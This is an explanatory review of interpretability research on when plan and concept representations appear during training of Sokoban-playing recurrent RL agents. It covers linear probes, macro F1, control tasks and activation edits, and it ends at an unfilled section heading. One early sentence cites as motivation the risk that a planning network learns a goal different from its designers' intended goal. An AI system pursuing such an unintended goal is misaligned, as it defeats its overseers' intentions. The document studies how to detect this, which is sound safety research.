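# When concept and plan representations emerge during reinforcement learning training

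## Agents, concepts, plans and the times at which they can appear

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training does not specify how the network should represent its task, but researchers have found that the numbers trained game-playing networks compute between input and move represent features of the game that a person would recognise and, in some networks, moves that the agent will make dozens of steps later.

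Researchers want to know when during training representations of concepts and plans appear, and whether an agent starts to plan when it starts to represent plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) give one reason in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning may have learned a different goal from the one its designers trained for, and knowing how networks learn to plan could help people notice such a mismatch. Most of the direct evidence comes from agents that play a single puzzle game, Sokoban.

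### Learning from reward

An agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward and the next observation. Those four items make up one transition, and researchers count the length of training in transitions. A run from a starting position to an end (a solved puzzle, say, or a time limit) is an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards discounted:

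G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a common choice for Sokoban, a reward thirty steps away counts about 40 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, given the observations so far. The value estimates the return the agent will collect if it keeps following that policy. Actor-critic training, the method used for the Sokoban agents, makes an action more likely if the return that follows it exceeds the value estimate and less likely if the return falls short. The update has no term for concepts or plans. It changes the policy's weights in proportion to (g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t), where g_t is the measured return, v_t is the value estimate, and ∇ log π(a_t) is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely.

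Weights change only through training, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Hidden activations are the intermediate values that the network computes between observation and output, and it recomputes them for every observation. To find out whether a network represented something after ten million transitions, a researcher loads the checkpoint from that point, runs it on some puzzles, and looks at the activations.

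A model-based agent has a component that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and usually a procedure for using those predictions. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over a learned model and picks the action with the best predicted long-run result. A model-free agent has no such component. These labels describe how an agent was built, and we can infer little from them about what it learns during training. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that even agents with an explicit learned model can earn high reward on simple control tasks when the model's predictions diverge within a few steps from what the agent infers from the real observations. If reward is a poor guide to the quality of a built-in model, it is probably no better a guide to whether a model-free agent has learned something like one.

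### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The version in these studies has a playable area of eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The agent cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently.

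In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and −1 for each box it pushes off one. It also loses 0.01 per step. The agent gets the reward for placing a box immediately, even if that placement makes the level unsolvable, so the reward scheme encourages greedy behavior.

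The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its easiest part, "unfiltered", has 900,000 training levels, and a typical unfiltered level takes about thirty moves to solve. For the "medium" levels, the researchers generated new ones and kept only those that a weaker agent had failed to solve in ten attempts.

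### One decision of a DRC agent

Guez and colleagues also designed the agent, which is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent unit that carries a memory from one step to the next and learns what to keep. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates each square from the squares around it. DRC(D,N) has a stack of D ConvLSTM layers that runs N times before every action, and each run is called a tick. Most of the studies use DRC(3,3).

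Suppose the agent has just received observation x_t. An encoder turns the board into a grid i_t with 32 numbers per square. Layer 1 combines this encoding with its own memory and with what layer 3 produced on the previous tick, and writes a new memory and an output. Layer 2 does the same with the output of layer 1, and layer 3 with the output of layer 2. That is one tick. The stack then runs twice more on the same observation, with the same weights but with updated memories. If s is the combined state of all three layers and f_θ one pass through the stack, then

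s_{t,0} = s_{t−1},  s_{t,n} = f_θ(i_t, s_{t,n−1}) for n = 1, 2, 3,  s_t = s_{t,3}.

After the third tick, the output of layer 3, joined with the encoding, feeds a small ordinary network that produces the policy and the value. During training the agent samples its action from the policy; after training it takes the action with the highest score. When the next observation arrives, the stack starts from s_t rather than from a blank memory, so it can continue computation it did not finish in the previous step.

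The network's memory has the same spatial layout as the board. In Bush and colleagues' version, each layer holds 32 memory values for every square, which lets researchers examine what the network represents about a particular square. The convolutions reach only one square in each direction, so local information spreads step by step, but a shortcut also gives every square an average and a maximum over the whole board.

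Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues each trained their own DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million transitions on a symbolic 8×8 board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about two billion transitions on a 10×10 image whose outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is the same. The penalty per step was ten times higher in the longer run.

### The original claim

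Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, judging whether a network plans by its behaviour rather than its internal workings. They objected to definitions that require explicit deliberation with a model, as many do, because these would exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They proposed instead that a planning agent should generalise across a huge space of situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time to think.

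DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of unseen unfiltered levels. When it was trained on only 10,000 distinct levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. After training with four boxes, it could also handle seven, though its performance fell by 3.5 per cent. When the researchers forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start of an episode, it solved about 5 per cent more medium levels. They concluded that a model-free agent can learn many of the behavioural characteristics of planning.

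The evidence supports that modest conclusion about planning-like behaviour, but it did not settle whether the agent was planning. Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so a good local rule that it learns in one corner works in all the others, and the network will generalise well and learn fast without looking ahead. Extra ticks give information time to cross the board, which could help a heuristic as much as a plan. A high solve rate is even weaker evidence of planning, because in Guez and colleagues' comparison a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between steps, reached 96 per cent.

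### Concept, plan, planning, search

Researchers who look inside an agent for concepts define a concept as a rule that assigns each input, or part of an input, to one of a few classes a person can understand. For example, "number of empty targets" is a concept with the classes one to four. Bush and colleagues work with concepts about single squares. The most important is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, with the classes up, down, left, right and never. The correct class depends on what the agent goes on to do. Because the agent's behaviour changes during training, the correct classes for the same board can differ between two checkpoints.

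The two groups build on concepts of this kind to define planning, but in different ways. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. They don't require the usual explicit world model, but the agent must still predict consequences somehow.

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Every agent that keeps moving has a plan in this sense, so their second definition matters more. A network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model m, such as a logistic regression, can predict the future action a_k from the present neural state z_t and a hypothetical later board s_k (so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average), and if editing z_t changes the later actions as m predicts. They define search separately, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating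 their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

A position from Bush and colleagues' experiments shows how one of these can be present without the others. A dead-end corridor one square wide has a target on its first square. Box A is just outside, and the agent is placed so that one push would put A on that target. Box B and a second target are deep in the corridor. Pushing A onto the first target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve the level, the agent has to push A aside, enter the corridor, push B onto the second target, and come back out before pushing A onto the first. Bush and colleagues' fully trained agent fails all 200 levels of this type unless it gets time to compute before moving. The four hypothetical agents below all correctly push A aside.

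| What happens inside | Causally represented plan | Planning in Bush and colleagues' sense | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned reflex: never plug a corridor with a box in it. No later move is represented. | No | No | No |
| A fixed recipe writes out the whole route, deepest target first, and the agent follows it. Nothing checks where the route leads. | Yes | No | No |
| The activations first hold the greedy route, register the blocked corridor, and change to the detour. | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
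| The activations hold the greedy route and the detour, with a predicted outcome for each, and the better one wins. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The recipe in the second row is arguable, since one could say that training did the evaluating in advance and stored the result in the weights. This is the same imitation problem as in Guez and colleagues. The revising agent is even harder to judge because it has, in a sense, produced two plans in succession but has never compared their values.

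Real DRC agents are borderline cases. Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions they observed as signs of evaluation, and say the process resembles a search forward from boxes and backward from targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan but no sign of a value attached to each candidate, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced a mechanism in the weights that extends routes, prunes them back from obstacles, and lets strongly active route segments suppress conflicting weaker ones. Whether selection by activation strength counts as selecting "the plan with the highest value" depends partly on how those words are defined.

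A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents before it takes them. Planning is choosing actions by forming plans and evaluating them by their predicted consequences. Search is planning that considers several candidate plans and selects among them. Evidence that an agent represents a plan is therefore not enough to show that it chooses its actions by planning.

### Training time, layers and ticks

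"The plan emerges gradually" can describe three different processes in a DRC agent. Over training, the weights change, and researchers track this change across checkpoints. Within one tick, the weights are fixed and the computation passes from layer 1 to layer 3, each with its own weights. Within one decision, the same three layers run for three ticks, so only the activations differ between ticks. Ticks also add up across time steps because the memory carries over, so an agent that stands still for five steps gets fifteen extra ticks on an unchanged board.

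Layers and ticks can partly substitute for each other. DRC(9,1) runs nine layers for one tick and DRC(1,9) runs one layer for nine ticks, so both make nine ConvLSTM passes per action. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has layers but no ticks. Its representation of future box moves improves through the early and middle layers, but not from one time step to the next, because it computes everything afresh from each observation.

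Watching a finished agent's plan sharpen over fifteen ticks does not show when in training the agent acquired that ability. It could have acquired it after five million transitions or after two hundred million. Dating the ability requires comparing the same layer and tick across successive checkpoints, for instance layer 3 after the last tick. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million. With three layers and three ticks, that makes 450 combinations of checkpoint, layer and tick in which to look for the same concept at a single time step.

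### Four things that can emerge

Even along the axis of training, "emergence" covers several events, and each needs its own measurement:

1. A concept becomes decodable. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations, reads the concept off better than a similar probe can from the raw observation.
2. The concept starts to influence action. An intervention, which is an edit to the activations, changes behaviour as the edited concept predicts.
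3. The representation improves with extra computation, so that later ticks predict the agent's future moves better than earlier ones.
4. Performance improves because of it. The agent solves levels that it would otherwise fail, and it does so thanks to the better plan.

These need not appear at the same time. Information can sit in the activations as a by-product that no later layer uses, in which case a probe finds it but intervening on it has no effect. A network might also act on a concept that it stores in a form a linear probe cannot read, so that the concept would seem to emerge later than it did. A plan may also get more accurate over the ticks on levels that the agent would have solved anyway.

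The fourth event is the hardest to establish because it involves a causal claim. Researchers usually measure it by giving the agent thinking steps at the start of an episode, during which it computes but may not move. The extra share of levels it then solves is its thinking benefit. But the extra computation might help for some reason unconnected with the plan. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the representation and the benefit appearing in the same stretch of training does not show that the process using the representation produces the benefit. They therefore also measured how much the plans themselves improve during thinking steps. This evidence is stronger but still inconclusive, since almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so any two measures will tend to rise together. A direct test would disrupt the plan at each checkpoint and see whether the benefit disappears.

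Thinking benefit has another problem as a measure of ability. It is the difference between two solve rates, so it is near zero both for an agent that cannot plan and for one that plans so well in its normal three ticks that more time does not help.

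## How probes date a representation

To find out when a representation appears, researchers train a linear probe on the activations of each checkpoint and plot its score against training time. The method takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But the score depends on several things besides what the network represents, some of which also change during training.

### From checkpoint to curve

Bush and colleagues ran each of their 50 Sokoban checkpoints for 1,000 episodes on training levels and 500 on validation levels. After the last tick of every step, they recorded the cell state, the grid of memory values in each ConvLSTM layer. They trained the probe on the data from the training levels and tested it on the data from the validation levels.

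They then labelled every square of every recorded board with two concepts. Agent Approach Direction is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Box Push Direction, described earlier, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. A concept's label is "never" if the corresponding step or push does not happen in the rest of the episode.

Suppose one box remains, and a row contains, from left to right, the agent, an empty square, the box and its target. The agent solves the level by moving right twice. Before the first move, Agent Approach Direction is "right" for the empty square and the box's square, since the agent will step onto both. Box Push Direction is "right" only for the box's square. Every other label is "never". After the first move, the agent is standing on the formerly empty square and won't step onto it again, so that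 square's Agent Approach Direction becomes "never".

A researcher can fill in these labels only after the episode ends, by working back through the recorded moves. In Bush and colleagues' notation, the class of square (i, j) on board x_t is C(x_t, (i, j), θ), where θ stands for the agent's weights, on which its behaviour depends. (The class also depends on earlier observations, because the agent has a memory.)

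For each square, the probe takes the vector g of 32 cell-state values stored there and computes a score, or logit, for each class k:

l_k = w_kᵀ g

Here w_k is a weight vector with the same number of entries as g, so the logit is large when g points in the direction of w_k. The probe predicts the class with the highest logit. Training uses logistic regression to adjust the five vectors so that the correct class becomes more probable, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. The probe applies the same five vectors to all 64 squares. This "1x1" probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, and a "3x3" probe, which also takes the activations of the eight neighbouring squares, has 1,440. The trained probe's score on the validation episodes gives one point on the curve.

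Early probes probably get about three times as many examples as late ones, because an agent that solves nothing plays until the time limit of 115 to 120 steps, while the finished agent produced about 36 transitions per training episode. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain low early scores.

Bush and colleagues trained five probes on the finished agent from different random starts, and the scores barely differ. But all five use activations from a single agent, so the spread in their scores doesn't show how much the date of emergence would vary if someone trained the agent again. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) instead reports probe scores averaged over ten separately trained models.

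Turning a curve into a date requires a rule. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed 19 checkpoints of two language models and dated each concept by the steepest rise in its score. For a score M at checkpoints t_1 < … < t_N, they find the interval with the largest value of

(M(t_{i+1}) − M(t_i)) / (log t_{i+1} − log t_i)

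and set the date at √(t_i t_{i+1}), the middle of that interval in log time. Their checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly in log time. On checkpoints a fixed million transitions apart, the same rule can give odd results. A rise of 0.5 between one and two million transitions has a slope of 0.72, while a rise of only 0.05 between 20 and 21 million has a slope of 1.02, so the rule would pick the small late rise. Bush and colleagues give no single date. They show the whole curve and conclude that the representations largely emerge early.

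### Macro F1

Most squares on a Sokoban board have the label "never", because the agent solves the level without going near them or because they are walls. A probe can therefore be right most of the time without predicting any moves. Bush and colleagues score probes with macro F1 to avoid rewarding this.

For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of squares in that class that the probe labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so "left" counts as much as "never" even though "left" is far rarer.

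These are their results for Agent Approach Direction in the finished agent. The baseline is a 1x1 probe that receives the contents of the square instead of the agent's activations.

| Class | Baseline recall | Baseline F1 | Layer 3 recall | Layer 3 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.998 | 0.905 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.840 |
| Down | 0 | 0 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.796 |
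| Right | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.226 | | 0.852 |

The baseline's macro F1 is (0.905 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.226) / 5 = 0.226, which equals its F1 for "right" only by coincidence. Layer 3's macro F1 is 4.258 / 5 = 0.852.

The difference between the baseline and layer 3 would look much smaller in accuracy than in macro F1. If the four directions are about equally common, the baseline's precision and recall imply that about 80 per cent of squares are "never". The baseline's accuracy is then about 81 per cent and layer 3's about 95 per cent. A probe that predicted "never" everywhere would reach 80 per cent accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.18.

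Macro F1 has its own drawback for comparing checkpoints, because F1 depends on how common a class is. A probe might find 80 per cent of the "left" squares and wrongly assign "left" to 2 per cent of the others. Its F1 for that class is 0.73 if 5 per cent of squares are "left" and 0.81 if 10 per cent are, although it separates the classes equally well in both cases. An agent's routes change as it learns, which changes the class frequencies, and this alone may cause some of the movement in a training curve.

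### Controls

The activations are computed from the observations so far, so they can't contain more information about the agent's future than those observations do. But the network can compute something from the observations and store the result in a form that is easy to read. A high probe score shows that the network has done this only if the probe hasn't done the computation itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all of its input.

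One precaution is to use a small probe. A linear probe with 160 weights can't compute a route around a wall. However, it can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

The raw-observation baseline measures how much the probe could do without the network, but the 1x1 version is very easy to beat. It receives only one square, which has seven possible contents in Bush and colleagues' version of Sokoban, so it can make at most seven different predictions. When it also receives the eight neighbouring squares, its macro F1 for Agent Approach Direction doubles to 0.46. The layer 3 probe gains much less from the neighbours, going from 0.85 to 0.90, which Bush and colleagues take as evidence that the agent stores the concept at the square itself. With the neighbours included, the gap between the probe and the baseline is still large, but much smaller than in the 1x1 comparison.

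Even the 3x3 baseline is at a disadvantage, because the convolutions and the whole-board shortcut bring information from distant squares into the cell state at each square. An untrained copy of the same network would be a fairer comparison, since it mixes information between squares in a similar way but has learned nothing. The earliest checkpoint in a training curve is close to such a network.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for what a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe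 scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3, but scored 92.8 on random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5.

They also found that selectivity can reverse a comparison between two representations. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Probes may do better on the first layer because it makes words easier to recognise. Similarly, a raw probe score may rise during training because boards become easier to tell apart in the activations. Wang and colleagues guard against this by training a control probe at every checkpoint and plotting selectivity instead of the raw score.

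Researchers disagree about how to construct the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, while a control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for a control task simply memorises each word's tag, so the control task is quite unlike the task it is supposed to control for.

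Sokoban has no obvious equivalent of a word, but a square's position on the board could serve as one. The agent can't push a box out of a corner, so a probe that recovered only position could predict some labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the outcome its probes predict depends heavily on a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe beats this control only if it picks up something other than position. Both controls would also work for board squares.

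### Recent practice in reinforcement learning

Recent reinforcement learning studies tend to combine several of these controls. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games, and compared the results with probes on raw pixels, on a randomly initialised model and on shuffled labels. The probes were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS reached 0.85, while all three controls scored below zero. For the paddle's position, the probe reached 0.999, but so did a probe on raw pixels. Without the raw-pixel control, IRIS would have seemed to learn the paddle's position better than the ball's.

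Zhang also compared linear probes with small nonlinear ones. The two differed little in IRIS, but in one of DIAMOND's late layers the linear probe for the ball's position failed, with an R² of −0.27, while the nonlinear probe reached 0.91. A researcher who used only linear probes at that layer might conclude that a representation of the ball's position never emerged.

For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes of increasing size on both true and shuffled labels. If larger probes improve much more on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, the activations probably contain information that a linear probe could not extract. Each label is the fraction of the episode remaining, so, as in Sokoban, it is available only after the episode ends.

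Another kind of control changes how the agent is trained. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a model-free recurrent agent had an extra training objective for predicting position. A single decoder could recover the agent's past and future positions in many arenas, but decoding fell to chance when the researchers removed that objective. In that case, reward alone was not enough to produce the representation.

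### Retraining the probe

Bush and colleagues train new probes at every checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour. A probe trained on the finished agent has learned to predict what that agent will do, but the agent at two million transitions behaves differently.

Even when the labels stay the same, training can also move a concept to a different direction in activation space, so that the old w_k no longer fits. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes language model probes whose performance fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery needed a more general linear map. An old probe's failure on a new checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the information has gone.

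Not all probes go out of date so quickly. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a language model's performance. One type, trained on the model at 400,000 steps, still scored 0.74 at 2.6 million steps, where 0.5 is chance. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred with little loss between a base language model and the same model after further training, as long as the researchers read the activations at the text itself. Retraining the probe removes the need to know how fast directions drift in a DRC agent, which is an open question.

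### When behaviour becomes predictable

Retraining the probe leaves a serious confound, because the labels are the agent's own future moves, which are erratic early in training. If an agent represents a ten-step route perfectly but samples its actions, picking the represented one with a probability of 0.6 at each step, it will follow the whole route 0.6 per cent of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.98, it will follow the route 82 per cent of the time. The probe's score will rise steeply even though the representation has not improved.

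Taking the highest-scoring action instead of sampling removes this randomness, and Sokoban is deterministic. But an early policy may still depend on small details of the board in ways that make its actions very hard to predict several steps ahead. An early policy can also be easy to predict, because if the agent gets stuck against a wall, "never" is correct almost everywhere.

So a rising curve has at least two explanations. The agent may be getting better at representing its future moves, or those moves may be getting easier to represent. Both probably happen in any agent that is learning, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

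Even with fixed labels, a probe curve may not track learning closely. Wang and colleagues used labels, such as parts of speech, that do not depend on the model's behaviour. They note that studies of this type assume that changes in probe performance reflect the model's acquisition of a concept, and that no one has independently validated this assumption. They also measured how strongly the gradients of the training loss concentrate on a concept's directions. This measure first peaked before the probe's steepest rise for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. Training may therefore act on a concept's directions before the probe shows its largest gain.

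Another of Bush and colleagues' measurements is less exposed to the confound. At each checkpoint, they gave the agent five thinking steps and compared the probe's macro F1 at the first and fifteenth ticks. The weights and future moves are the same at both ticks, so a gain can't come from behaviour becoming more predictable between them. However, noisy behaviour lowers both scores and could hide a gain in the early checkpoints. The researchers also trained the probes on activations from the last tick of a step, so the probes may fit the first tick badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the plan.

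### Tests that would separate the two

The simplest test is to use the same labels at every checkpoint. A researcher could record a set of episodes from the finished agent, run every checkpoint on those boards, and train each probe to predict what the finished agent did. The labels would then be equally predictable throughout, so any rise in the score would have to come from the activations. This measures something slightly different, because an early agent might have a clear plan that differs from the finished agent's. Fixed labels are the norm in other settings. The chess concepts that researchers probed for in the game-playing program AlphaZero depend only on the position, and in *Emergent temporal abstractions* the labels are the subgoals behind the recorded behaviour that the model trained on. Changing labels therefore can't explain why the probes in that paper got worse on models trained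 beyond 100,000 steps.

Another approach is to measure directly how predictable the agent's behavior is. At each checkpoint, a researcher would train a strong nonlinear predictor to guess the agent's future moves from observations alone. The predictor's accuracy estimates the ceiling on how well those moves can be predicted. If the ceiling rises in step with the probe's score, predictability could explain the rise in the score, but a rising score with a flat ceiling would suggest a change in the representation. A weak predictor would set the estimated ceiling too low.

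The closest experiment to this used fully trained agents. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four types of Sokoban agent for 25 million transitions each, including a DRC agent and MuZero. They then trained a network to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was right 40 per cent of the time when given only the current board and action, and 87 per cent of the time when also given MuZero's explicit plan. Access to the DRC agent's hidden states improved predictions only moderately, and Chung and colleagues caution that these states might contain plans or might just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The same ambiguity affects every comparison with an observation baseline. Their baseline also received only the current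 board, while the DRC agent carries a memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't quite show the most that could be predicted from observations alone.

A third test applies a probe trained at one checkpoint to activations from another. If a probe trained on activations after 50 million transitions also works on activations after five million, the earlier network already stored the concept along the same directions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the concept could be missing, the directions could have moved, or the agent could be behaving differently. Fitting a linear map between the two sets of activations first would correct for moved directions, and using the same labels for both checkpoints would control for changed behaviour.

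Bush and colleagues report none of these tests for their checkpoints. They give observation baselines only for the finished agent, so we can't tell from their curve how much of the early rise would also appear with a probe on the raw board.

### Editing the activations

An agent may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent's action changes accordingly. In Taufeeque and colleagues' fully trained agent, a probe for the box that the agent will move next had an F1 of 74 per cent, but these edits changed the action accordingly in only about 5 per cent of cases.

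Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector for the desired class to the cell state at the chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the logit of class k by ‖w_k‖², the squared length of the vector, whatever the logit was before, so the edit can be too weak on one board and stronger than needed on another. They also tried multiplying w_k by a strength α, and found that interventions worked less well when α was very low or very high. They suggest that a weak edit hardly changes the representation, while a strong one produces activations unlike any the network normally computes.

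Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest edit that brings the logit up to a target α. For a probe vector p and activations h,

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If ‖p‖² is 4, the current logit h·p is 10 and the target is 30, the formula adds 5p, and the new logit is 10 + 5 × 4 = 30. If the logit is already above 30, nothing changes. They also set the logits of the competing directions to zero. Because the edit depends on the current activations, they could use it at any step of any level. They report that they needed this precision to see causal effects on hard levels. Bush and colleagues instead used levels they had built for the purpose.

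Either edit can show that a direction in activation space influences behaviour, but only if other edits of similar size don't have the same effect. Bush and colleagues checked this with random vectors scaled to about the same length. Zhang's interventions on IRIS are weaker evidence. The further Zhang pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the more the model's predictions changed, but a large enough push in almost any direction might do that. The measure also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

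The added vector can disturb other information stored along overlapping directions, so a success with the smallest edit, which changes as little as possible, is easier to attribute to the concept. Neither method shows that the agent evaluates plans or that the network needs the representation in normal play. To test whether the network needs it, a researcher would have to remove the information and see whether performance drops.

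How long an edit stays in place also matters. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by a longer route than it would normally take. This is a demanding criterion, but they repeated part of the edit at every step, marking the squares of the short route as "never". The agent may have kept to the long route partly because of this repeated marking.

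Both groups intervened on agents that had finished training. Making the same edits at each checkpoint would show when a represented plan starts to influence the agent's actions. It would also help with the confound, because if an edit steers an erratic agent more often than a random vector does, that is evidence of a working representation even where the probe's score is low.

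## What the finished Sokoban agents represent

Researchers need to know what to look for before they can tell when a representation emerges during training. They learned this from fully trained agents, first by probing and editing activations and later by reading the plan, and the rules that build it, directly from the network.

### The decoded plan

Bush and colleagues trained the probes for their finished agent on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Layer 3 reaches the macro F1 of 0.85 for Agent Approach Direction reported earlier, and the other layers come close. Probes on layer 2 do slightly better than probes on layer 1, and probes on every layer do far better than the raw-observation baseline for both concepts. Bush and colleagues suggest that each layer holds a version of the same plan, which the network refines from layer to layer. The small differences between layers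 give that idea little support, but they don't rule it out, because layer 1 has already received layer 3's output from the previous tick by the last tick, so any gap between them would have had time to close.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded classes as arrows on the board to see whether they form a plan, which a score averaged over squares doesn't show. The arrows mostly join into continuous paths, the box arrows lead from particular boxes to particular targets, and together they often form a complete solution within the first few steps of an episode. The probe classifies each square from that square's activations alone, so the continuity of the paths can't come from the probe.

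Most mistakes in the decoded plans are a few wrong arrows in the agent's own path, where it is walking rather than pushing a box. The box routes have far fewer mistakes, and later steps almost always correct the errors. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans routes for the boxes and fills in its own movements around them.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same ordering in the DRC(3,3) they had trained. They tested it on Boxoban's "hard" levels, which Guez and colleagues had selected because stronger agents failed them. The probe's input was 192 numbers per square, taken from all three layers. It reached an F1 of 86.4 per cent for box directions and 72.3 per cent for agent directions, and it predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

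### How the plan forms within an episode

Bush and colleagues made their finished agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the fifteen ticks. They compared each decoded plan with what the agent went on to do. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

Bush and colleagues built levels with easy-to-follow routes to see what changes from tick to tick. In one, the arrows start at the bottom-right box and extend forward until they meet a partial route leading to the top-right target. In another, they start at the lower-right target and extend backward, reaching the lower-right box by the fifth tick. Several routes can grow during a single tick because a convolution updates every square at once, whereas a standard search program expands one position at a time. Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallelised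 bidirectional search. Sokoban suits this search unusually well because the boxes are obvious starting points for searching forward and the targets are obvious starting points for searching backward.

The decoded plans also change when they contain a serious flaw. In one level, the probe decodes the shortest route for the upper-left box after the first tick, which runs down a corridor to the central target. This route can't work because the box would plug the corridor, so the agent could neither get behind it to finish the push nor reach the lower-left box. Over the next ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces this one. In another level, two boxes have routes to the same target for the first three ticks. One box can't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the other box's route leads elsewhere.

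Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels unlike any in training. It still formed routes from boxes to targets with five or six boxes, and even when the board didn't contain the agent, although some of those routes later faded. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the decoded plan went around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept to the old route in two. The agent seems better at repairing a broken plan than at improving one that works. Bush and colleagues conjecture that it treats some routes as finished.

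These are hand-picked examples, usually five for each pattern, and the researchers don't report how often each pattern occurs in ordinary levels. They ran one quantitative test, on the dead-end corridor levels described earlier, where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target shuts the agent out. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares, and three steps when it was 14.

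This could happen because a route has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first move, or because a heuristic needs time to carry information about the distant box across the board. The decoded plans favour the first explanation. In the examples from the longest corridors, the agent's path extends backward from the far box, and the plan for the first push changes once that path reaches the entrance.

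### Steering the agent with its own plan

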